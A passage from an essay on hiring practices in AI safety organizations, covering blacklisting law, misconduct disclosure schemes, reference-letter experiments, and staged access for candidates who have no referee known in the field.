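Smith took the construction company Carillion to an employment tribunal. Carillion accepted that he had been blacklisted, but he lost because he had worked for it through a subcontractor. Other workers did better in the High Court, where several unions settled with the companies in 2016. One of the unions, GMB (2016), announced £5.4 million for 116 members, an average of about £47,000 each, plus legal costs and an apology.

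*The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* forbid anyone to compile, use, sell or supply a list of trade union members or activists that is meant to help employers discriminate against them. People who lose work because of such a list can complain to a tribunal or sue for damages, including for injured feelings. But a list of researchers who supposedly can't keep secrets would fall outside the ban unless it was really about union activity.

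The government plans to extend the ban in 2027, according to its *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026). In *A new era of industrial relations under the Employment Rights Act 2025*, the law firm DWF expects the new rules to cover lists made by third parties, lists first compiled for an innocent purpose, and lists generated by AI. These changes still relate to trade unions, so for most candidates in AI safety the main British protection will remain data protection law, which lets them ask an employer for the information it holds about them.

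### How a small field can get the same result with no list

Suppose Reyes applies to eight employers and funders. Ten people know her work well, and one of them wrongly believes that she leaks. If each of the eight calls three of the ten at random, each has a 30 percent chance of reaching the critic, and the chance that all eight hear the false claim is about 1 in 15,000. But if all eight call the same three well-known people, that chance is 30 percent.

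On average, the same number of employers hear the story either way. But when they choose referees separately, Reyes will almost certainly find an employer who hasn't heard it. When they all rely on the same three people, a single critic can shut her out of the field, even though nobody has written anything down or agreed to exclude her. Each rejection may also make the next more likely, since a candidate whom seven employers have turned down looks risky to the eighth.

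The hiring manager can ask each referee, "How many other employers have you spoken to about her?" If Okafor has already talked to four employers, the manager should find a referee whom nobody else has called. Okafor should also remember whom he has told, because if he learns about Lind's email, only he can correct what he said to all four.

There seems to be no documented case of a shared blacklist of job candidates in AI safety. People in effective altruism have publicly accused its organizations and funders of keeping blacklists, and some did so anonymously because they were afraid of being put on one. The accusers don't seem to have produced a copy of a list or a named person who admits having used one. Some critics also say that a major funder cut off whole organizations for working in areas it wanted to leave. Even if true, that was one funder's decision about organizations, not a secret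 file on individuals.

The lack of evidence of a blacklist is only mildly reassuring. The Consulting Association operated for about 16 years, and workers who suspected it existed couldn't prove it. But someone who keeps being rejected in a competitive field may suspect a blacklist when there is none. Employers can reduce both problems by giving rejected candidates a real reason.

### Three formal systems for sharing findings

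Employers in other fields have tried to warn each other about misconduct without keeping secret files. Aid agencies set up the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme to stop people who commit sexual misconduct at one agency from quietly moving to another. The hiring agency uses a form to ask the applicant's previous employers whether they found that the applicant had committed sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment, and whether they are investigating such an allegation now. A previous employer can reply that it is unable to answer and explain why. The answers go straight to the hiring agency, which makes its own decision, so the scheme doesn't need a central list of names.

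More than 380 organizations now take part in the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme. The scheme's *Stopping perpetrators of sexual misconduct moving between organisations undetected* reports over 220,000 checks and 677 rejected applications. Its *Implementation Data* covers 2019 to 2023, when members rejected 385 applications in 87,084 recruitments, or about one in 226. Some of these applicants were rejected because information was missing, so not all 385 are proven offenders. About 13 percent of requests got no response. The scheme counted no upheld complaints or lawsuits in those years, which is encouraging, although a rejected applicant may not know enough to complain.

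AI safety employers could replace the question about sexual misconduct with one about knowingly disclosing protected information. But a yes-or-no answer wouldn't show what the person did. OpenAI says Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the safety staff it fired in 2026, mishandled sensitive information. If OpenAI answered yes about one of them, the next employer would learn only what newspapers had already reported.

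The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks and other financial companies, requires firms to get **regulatory references** before they appoint a senior manager or certain other staff who could do serious harm. The hiring firm asks the candidate's employers from the past six years. A regulated firm that receives the request must disclose any breach of the conduct rules that led to disciplinary action, and describe the facts. The six-year limit does not apply to serious misconduct.

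For six years after a person leaves, the old firm generally has to update their current employer if it discovers something that would have significantly changed the reference. The FCA also expects references to be fair and based on documented facts, and doesn't require firms to pass on allegations they haven't properly verified. Fairness normally means that the employee has had a chance to comment on the allegation, for instance during the disciplinary process, though not necessarily on the reference itself. Firms may not sign agreements that would stop them from making these disclosures, including settlements with dismissed bankers.

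Both systems depend on an employer having investigated something. **Allegation escrows** are for cases where nobody has complained yet. *Information Escrows* (2012), by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, proposes that a victim of harassment could leave a sealed report with a trusted intermediary. The intermediary passes it on only if a set number of other people, perhaps just one, report the same person, so nobody has to be the first to accuse a powerful colleague alone.

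Callisto, an American nonprofit that began by serving survivors of sexual assault on college campuses, built a system like this. A survivor enters something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number or a social media page, and the system encrypts it. In a later version, when two entries match, a lawyer contacts each survivor and explains the options, and the survivors decide what to do next.

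An escrow works only if enough people use it. Suppose a manager mistreats four junior colleagues. If each has a 20 percent chance of filing a report, the chance that at least two do is only 18 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the chance rises to 69 percent. Matches can also be misleading in a small field. If Lind and her labmate both report Reyes, the intermediary has two reports of one talk. The intermediary in an AI safety escrow should therefore accept only firsthand reports and check whether they describe separate incidents.

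The three systems would treat the same candidate quite differently:

| What happened | Disclosure scheme | Regulatory reference | Escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer investigated and found that she leaked a prompt | Reports the finding | Reports the finding and the facts | Nothing, unless two witnesses file |
| She resigned during an investigation | Reports it while it is open | May omit it until there is a finding, then updates | Nothing, unless two witnesses file |
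| She bullied two junior colleagues, who never complained | Nothing | Nothing | A match, if both file |
| She leaked something once and nobody noticed | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A few dozen AI safety employers could run something like the aid agencies' scheme, because it needs only a common form and a promise to complete it. They should also adopt finance's rules on describing the facts and correcting mistakes. Without a regulator to enforce the promise, some employers will ignore it, and universities and fellowship programs may never join. Very small organizations rarely hold formal investigations, so they may have nothing to report about someone who behaved terribly.

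Each employer should decide for itself what to do with the answers. If a "yes" from one member means that every member must refuse the candidate, the employers have created a blacklist, even if it is well documented.

An escrow could work alongside this for bullying and harassment, where the same person often has several victims. It would work poorly for leaks, because a single leak may do the damage and may have only one witness. An outside lawyer or nonprofit would have to run it, since few people will report a director to a body the director helps fund. The community health team already does some of this by hand, when someone asks it to act only if others complain.

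### What the law forbids

Under California Labor Code section 1050, it is a misdemeanor for a former employer to use a misrepresentation to prevent someone from getting a job, or to try to. Section 1054 lets the victim sue for three times their losses. If Reyes's last employer tells the nonprofit that it fired her for leaking when she actually resigned to finish her doctorate, she may have a claim.

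Section 1053 allows a former employer to give a truthful statement about why someone left, but only in response to a specific request. Volunteering the statement is itself evidence of a violation, which the employer would then have to rebut. An employer that calls others to warn them about Reyes, or adds her to a shared file before anyone has asked, therefore takes a bigger risk than one that answers a question about her.

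These sections concern former employers, so they probably don't apply to Okafor, who was only her colleague. They also don't prohibit keeping accurate information secret from the person it describes. An accurate file that several employers share could still break other laws. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers agencies that operate "on a cooperative nonprofit basis" as well as paid ones, so whoever runs the file may have to give candidates the same notices and copies as a commercial background checker.

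A bad reference can also be illegal retaliation. Shell Oil fired Charles Robinson in 1991, and he filed a federal complaint of race discrimination. While it was pending he applied for another job, and he said that Shell gave him a bad reference because of the complaint. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the law against retaliation protects former employees as well as current ones, reasoning that otherwise an employer could deter complaints about a dismissal by threatening to retaliate afterward. The Court did not decide whether Shell had retaliated.

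The ruling covers people who complain about discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. A researcher who gets a bad reference for warning that a model is dangerous would have to rely on whistleblower laws instead. A referee can still follow the same principle by leaving the complaint out of the reference. An employer that hears "she's always filing complaints" should also leave that out of its notes.

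### Rules for one employer's notes

The nonprofit can't control what other employers write down, but it can keep its own notes from becoming the start of a shared file. A candidate who wants to challenge a decision needs those notes to exist for a while, so deleting them immediately may not be the safest choice. The Consulting Association destroyed its lists every day, which helped to hide what it was doing.

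The law may also set a minimum time for keeping records. California Government Code section 12946 requires employers with at least five staff to keep application and personnel records for four years, and reference notes probably count. Once a nonprofit there has made its hiring decision, it should end the hiring team's access to the notes and lock them up until the four years are over. In Britain, employers may keep personal information only for as long as they need it, so they should usually delete the notes much earlier.

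The nonprofit could adopt this policy:

> We use reference notes only to decide whether to hire someone for a particular job and what access to give them. If the person applies again, we make new calls. We record what the referee saw, what the referee heard from others, and when it happened. We do not record guesses, nicknames, politics, health, union activity or complaints the person made about safety or discrimination. Until the decision, only the hiring manager, the second scorer and the person who reviews refusals may read the notes. After that, only [name] can open them, to answer a legal claim or a request from the candidate, and we record each time this happens. We delete the notes, including copies in email and chat, on [date] unless a dispute is still open. If the candidate disputes something, we attach their answer to the original note. If we learn that a note is wrong, we correct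 it, reconsider any decision that depended on it, and tell everyone we repeated it to. We do not share notes with other employers or funders.

The last rule is the hardest to keep, because the friend who calls about Reyes a year later will probably be someone the manager likes and wants to help. If the nonprofit hired Reyes, the manager can describe her work there once Reyes has agreed to the call. If it turned her down, the manager can only repeat what other people said about her. The manager can tell the friend, "We don't pass on what referees tell us. Ask her who has worked with her, and talk to them."

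## Judging a candidate whom nobody in the field knows

That advice works for Reyes because people in AI safety have worked with her. It doesn't help much with Ines Duarte, who applies when the nonprofit needs a second person to test unreleased models. Duarte has spent eight years in Porto looking for faults in the software that runs hospital infusion pumps. In the evenings, she taught herself to test language models, and she has published a small testing tool. The manager asks four well-connected friends about her, and none has heard of her.

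### Having no referee and having a bad one

If the nonprofit insists on a reference from somebody it knows, it will reject Duarte with the same email it sends to a candidate whom three colleagues have called a liar, even though it has learned nothing bad about Duarte.

In the earlier example of 1,000 finalists, a vague warning raised the estimated risk of a serious breach from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Nobody has said anything about Duarte, so her estimated risk is still about 1 percent. That is much closer to the 0.5 percent for a candidate with clean references, and well below the 5 percent at which refusing someone starts to make sense.

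Unknown candidates could be riskier as a group, because someone with a false identity is unlikely to have old friends in the field. But suppose 200 of the 1,000 finalists are unknown, and four of the ten dangerous ones are among them. An unknown finalist then has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, still far less than the risk after a warning.

Most people who lack a known referee lack one for ordinary reasons, such as where they live. *The curse of not being seen*, a post on the EA Forum, is by someone who lives in Rome and has mostly worked independently. Since 2019 the writer has sent about 70 applications to organizations connected with effective altruism and had about three first interviews. The writer admits that the applications may have been weak, and one person's record can't settle whether they were. But the writer's best referees are friends who could say little more than that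 the writer seems thoughtful and capable.

Career changers have a similar problem. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* describes organizations that complain of a shortage of senior managers but look mainly within the movement. Good managers outside it are used to being approached by recruiters and seldom apply for jobs with 200 applicants. They may have dozens of excellent referees whom the employer has never met.

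Foreign nationals may have done all their work in another country and language. People who left a bad employer can be even worse off, because they may know plenty of people in the field but be unable to ask the ones who saw their work to vouch for them. If Duarte had quit an AI safety organization after two years because the director bullied her, the director would be the obvious person to call, and Duarte might be safer with no history in the field.

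### What employers and funders ask for

The best-known EA Forum discussion of the problem began with sawyer's *EA is too reliant on personal connections* (2022). The post draws mostly on experience in the part of effective altruism that works on existential risk, and sawyer calls its views weakly held. In it, sawyer recommends that employers advertise in more places and stop assuming that only members of the community can believe in an organization's mission. On joining BERI, a nonprofit that supports existential risk research, sawyer shared the movement's values but wasn't part of the community.

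One reader replied that a program had asked applicants for a reference whom its head organizer knew personally. The program rejected the reader twice, and the reader doesn't know whether this was why.

Someone replying in the thread criticized requiring a referee the organizer knows, and cited EA Funds, which makes grants within the movement, as a good middle ground. On its form, EA Funds calls references from people in effective altruism and nearby communities "particularly useful, especially if we are likely to be familiar with their work". The rejected reader then explained that the program had only described such a referee as preferable, but saw little difference between that and EA Funds' wording, since either way the selection would probably favor people in the organizer's network. CEA's *Funding Approved Organizer*, a form on the Centre for Effective Altruism's site, has almost the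 same wording, but only after a statement that references are "entirely optional".

A stated preference is still better than a requirement, because an applicant like Duarte can apply. But she won't know what to send instead, and she may reasonably guess that she will lose to someone whose referee the employer knows. An employer could add one sentence: "If we don't know your referees, we will call them anyway and ask them the same questions."

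Other readers defended the use of connections. One pointed out that academic funders rely heavily on degrees from elite universities, which shut out a different set of people, and that anyone can get noticed in effective altruism by posting something useful online. Another feared that hiring from outside would bring in people who don't share the mission. In reply, sawyer guessed that about half of the similarity employers see in members of the community is just a shared way of speaking and knowledge of jargon. Jargon is an especially poor basis for trust when hiring, because anyone can learn it in a month.

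### What employers lose

Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. It also reports that 38 percent of those who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Many of these people have since worked in American laboratories and have colleagues who could recommend them, so the figures don't measure how many researchers would be unable to provide a known referee. They do show how much talent employers could lose by counting a foreign career against a candidate, and China is actively recruiting the same researchers.

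There is also talent in places where AI safety employers seldom look. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo et al., 2026) gives a central estimate of 1,121 people able to do machine learning research at 403 consulting firms, which have about 3.3 million employees in total. That is roughly as many people as all the dedicated AI safety organizations employed in 2025. The estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, is very rough. Its range is 252 to 3,165, and the same method found only nine such researchers at Anthropic, which is far too low. But even 252 people would be a large addition to a field of this size, and few of them are likely to have a referee whom a safety organization knows.

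### Two experiments with letters from strangers

Employers can learn from referees they have never met. The best evidence comes from two sets of experiments with young people looking for low-wage work.

For *The Value of Reference Letters* (2020), Abel, Burger and Piraino worked with South Africa's Department of Labour. They gave 441 unemployed people a one-page form on which a former employer could rate qualities such as reliability, work ethic and numeracy. About 31 percent returned a completed form. The researchers then sent 2,050 applications to real vacancies on these people's behalf, attaching the completed form to only some of each person's applications.

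Employers responded to 4.2 percent of applications without a letter and 6.7 percent of those with one. The response rate for women roughly doubled, while the rate for men hardly changed. The letters also helped employers choose better. Every applicant had taken a reading and arithmetic test whose scores employers never saw. A score one standard deviation higher raised the response rate by 2.6 percentage points when the application included a letter, but by only 0.6 points when it didn't.

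About one letter in nine gave top marks for everything. These letters didn't help applicants, apparently because employers didn't believe them, yet the applicants who had them did best on the test. So if Duarte's old boss has nothing but praise for her, the manager will learn more by asking for examples than by guessing whether the boss is exaggerating.

In a second experiment with 1,267 other job seekers, the researchers encouraged half to get a letter. Three months later, about 12 percent of the women in the comparison group had work, and the rate was about 6 percentage points higher among the women they had encouraged. They found no effect for men, and the overall effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

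*Information Frictions and Skill Signaling in the Youth Labor Market* (Heller and Kessler, 2024) describes a much larger experiment in New York. The city's summer program gives people aged 14 to 24 six weeks of paid work, which is the first job for about half of them. The study covered 43,409 participants from 2016 and 2017. The researchers randomly chose some of them and asked their supervisors to answer a short survey about each one. Software turned only the positive answers into a letter. It produced 8,780 letters, nearly all with the supervisor's contact details.

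Receiving a letter raised the chance of having a job the following year by about 3 percentage points, from a base of roughly 70 percent. Over four years it raised earnings by $1,349, or 4.9 percent. The gains went mainly to people whose supervisors had rated them highly. Those with lower ratings earned no more than they would have without a letter, which suggests that employers read the letters rather than rewarding anyone who had one.

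Heller and Kessler advertised a job of their own to 4,000 participants to see whether the letters had simply made people more confident. About 8 percent applied, both in the group eligible for letters and in the group that was not. The one bad effect of the letters was that students with low grades became less likely to finish high school on time, apparently because they were working.

A manager can conclude that a reference can be useful even when the employer has no tie to the referee, as long as the referee saw the person work and says something specific. Six weeks is also long enough for a supervisor to learn something about a worker. Among participants who got no letter, those whose supervisors rated them one standard deviation higher went on to earn about $1,458 more over four years, even after the researchers controlled for their background and work history.

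These results may not carry over to jobs like Duarte's. Neither team measured theft, leaks or discretion, so the experiments don't show what a letter would reveal about her honesty. A bad hire could also do harm that can't be undone, because the nonprofit can't take back a leaked prompt the way a shop can replace a bad cashier. The South African researchers didn't check that the letters were genuine, and the nonprofit would have to. The young people had almost nothing else to show an employer, whereas Duarte has eight years of work and a published tool. The nonprofit would probably learn less about her ability from a letter than those employers did.

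If everyone expects reference letters, they could also give employers too much power over staff and hurt people who have had one bad boss. Abel and colleagues consider this risk but think it is unlikely where people change jobs often. In AI safety, a person may have had only one employer, so the nonprofit should accept a letter from a coworker or client instead of the boss.

### What can stand in for a known referee

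The nonprofit can begin by confirming that Duarte is who she says she is. It checks her documents, meets her in person, and calls her old company through its switchboard rather than on a number she supplied. These checks guard against impostors, but they don't show whether Duarte is trustworthy.

The employer can then ask people who have worked with Duarte the same questions it asked Okafor. Referees from outside AI safety may have better answers than he did, because a hospital supplier, a bank or a defense contractor gives staff real secrets to keep. Duarte's old manager has watched her keep such secrets for years, while Okafor never saw Reyes handle anything more sensitive than an unpublished draft. But the hiring manager doesn't know how generous this referee tends to be, or what counts as strong praise in a Portuguese engineering firm.

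A paid work test shows what a candidate can do without relying on anyone's opinion of them. Schons and colleagues gave eight outside consultancies a three-day trial to build a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, with daily progress reports. Three firms scored above 90 percent and got a full recommendation, two got a conditional one, and three failed. So some outsiders could do the work very well. But the trial covered only one task and eight firms, selected from 97 that the researchers had approached, and it included no established safety researchers for comparison.

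They also gave the task to AI agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which scored between 30 and 40 percent. Much better models are now available than those from 2025, so an employer should assume that a candidate can hand much of a take-home test to an AI. The nonprofit can ask Duarte to explain her choices on a call afterward. The manager who wrote *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* describes a two-hour test for career advisers at 80,000 Hours, who spend most of that time discussing possible clients with a member of staff. A tester could discuss a dangerous result in the same way, and say whom to tell and in what order.

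The writer in Rome suggests judging anonymous work first and looking at names and references only after making a shortlist, so that a familiar name doesn't influence the score. The writer estimates that the extra work costs about $300 per hiring round. If the better hire is worth $200,000 more than the usual one, the method pays off when it finds such a person more than about once in 670 rounds. The $200,000 is a guess, but the method would still be cheap if the true figure were a tenth of that.

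A good score could also help Duarte with other employers. In *Job Search and Hiring with Two-sided Limited Information About Workseekers' Skills* (2021), researchers tested young South Africans who had little access to referral networks and gave some of them their results in a form that firms could trust, which improved their job prospects. If Duarte comes second, the nonprofit could give her a signed statement of the task and her score. However, a test like this provides almost no evidence about whether she would sell a secret.

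Supervised fellowships come closest to the New York program. A newcomer works under a mentor for some months, so one person in the field sees their work firsthand. The mentor may judge the newcomer too kindly, since a fellowship looks better when its graduates find jobs. Many people also can't leave a job or a family for three months. And if the organizer prefers applicants whose referees they know, unknown candidates face the same problem when they apply to the fellowship.

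The last substitute is to hire the person and widen their access over time. The nonprofit then relies less on what others say and more on what it sees. However, people behave well when they know they are being assessed, and somebody has to supervise them. The law may also limit how quickly their access can widen. Just Security notes that some foreign staff in the United States need an export license for controlled work, and that the employer must keep them away from it while the application is pending. US policy is to refuse Chinese nationals licenses for technical data on weapons, so a company might never be able to let them run certain tests. An employer should tell candidates this before they move to another country for the job.

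### Six months with Ines Duarte

Duarte's anonymous work sample ranks third out of 80, and the nonprofit calls three people who have worked with her. Her former manager says a sales director once asked Duarte for an unreleased pump's failure data before the regulator had seen it. Duarte refused and referred the director to the legal department. The nonprofit scores this a 5, and it is stronger than anything in Reyes's file. A hospital engineer never saw her handle anything confidential, so the nonprofit marks that reference an X. A colleague calls her careful but can't think of an example.

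Duarte then does a two-day paid test on a public model. The nonprofit has made the last part too long to finish, to see how candidates handle it. She writes "not run" next to it and explains what she would have tried. A candidate who invented a result would be a poor choice for a job in which others rely on the reports she writes.

The nonprofit offers Duarte a permanent job and will give her access in stages. A six-month trial contract would be safer for the nonprofit, but she would have to give up a secure job for it, and only people with savings could accept.

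| Period | What she can use | What the nonprofit looks for before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 and 2 | Released models and published test results | Accurate reports, including of her own mistakes |
| Months 3 and 4 | Unreleased models, on a logged connection, with a colleague reviewing her work | Whether she stays within her task and asks when a rule is unclear |
| Months 5 and 6 | Dangerous prompts, in a store that takes two people to open | Whether she follows the rules when they slow her down |
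| After month 6 | The same access as other testers | A yearly review, as for everyone |

The nonprofit writes these criteria down before she starts. Her supervisor and someone who doesn't manage her decide together on each step. If they say no, they tell her why and when they will reconsider.

In month 3 she notices a folder of test results is open to the whole staff. She reports it within the hour, and according to the log she opened only one file. In month 5 her old university invites her to give a talk. She first sends the slides to her supervisor, who removes two. Neither event proves much alone, but her supervisor has now seen her do what Okafor could only guess that Reyes would do. If she applies elsewhere in two years, she will have a referee who is known in the field.

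Six months is arbitrary, and nobody has tested whether it works better than three. It is also a burden on the nonprofit, because for four months Duarte can't do the most important part of her job, and a colleague spends a few hours a week reviewing her work. The nonprofit should use the same stages for Reyes. Okafor has never seen her work with a dangerous prompt either, and making only strangers wait would penalize candidates for not having friends in the field.

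A reader of *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* suggested that employers check what their filters miss by letting a few randomly chosen rejected candidates go on to the next round. If applicants without a known referee do as well there as the others, the employer has good reason to stop asking for one.

### The patient infiltrator

The most serious objection is that a trained agent could do everything Duarte did. The agent would have a real name, a real degree and former colleagues who sincerely admire them. They would do well on the work test, report the open folder and send in their slides. After six months they would have the dangerous prompts, and a foreign intelligence service willing to spend years on an operation would accept that delay.

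This is true, and no change to the plan would fix it. But an infiltrator can earn a vouch in much the same way, by joining a fellowship, helping people with their papers and being good company for a year or two. Two people vouched for Philby, and one of them was sincere. According to *EA is too reliant on personal connections*, systems built entirely on personal trust are more open to abuse, because employers who quickly trust a friend of a friend may come to run the whole organization on the assumption that everyone shares its values. An infiltrator with a vouch might get the prompts in the first week.

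Requiring a known referee does stop some infiltrators, because a vouch is one more thing to arrange and some will fail or not bother. Suppose that over ten years, employers in the field would otherwise hire 200 honest people whom nobody knows, and that five infiltrators also apply, three of whom have made friends in the field first. The requirement keeps out the other two infiltrators and all 200 honest newcomers. If a serious breach is 20 times as bad as losing a good researcher, the employers avoid harm equal to losing 40 good researchers, but they lose 200. With these numbers, the requirement is worth having only if a breach is more than 100 times as bad as losing a good researcher.

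That seems unlikely for most jobs in AI safety. It may well be true for the few people who look after model weights, and an employer can reasonably refuse to hire a stranger for that work. But a friend's recommendation is a weak safeguard for such a job too. The employer would do better to choose from people whose work it has watched for years, who by then could include Duarte, and to make sure that none of them can copy the weights alone.
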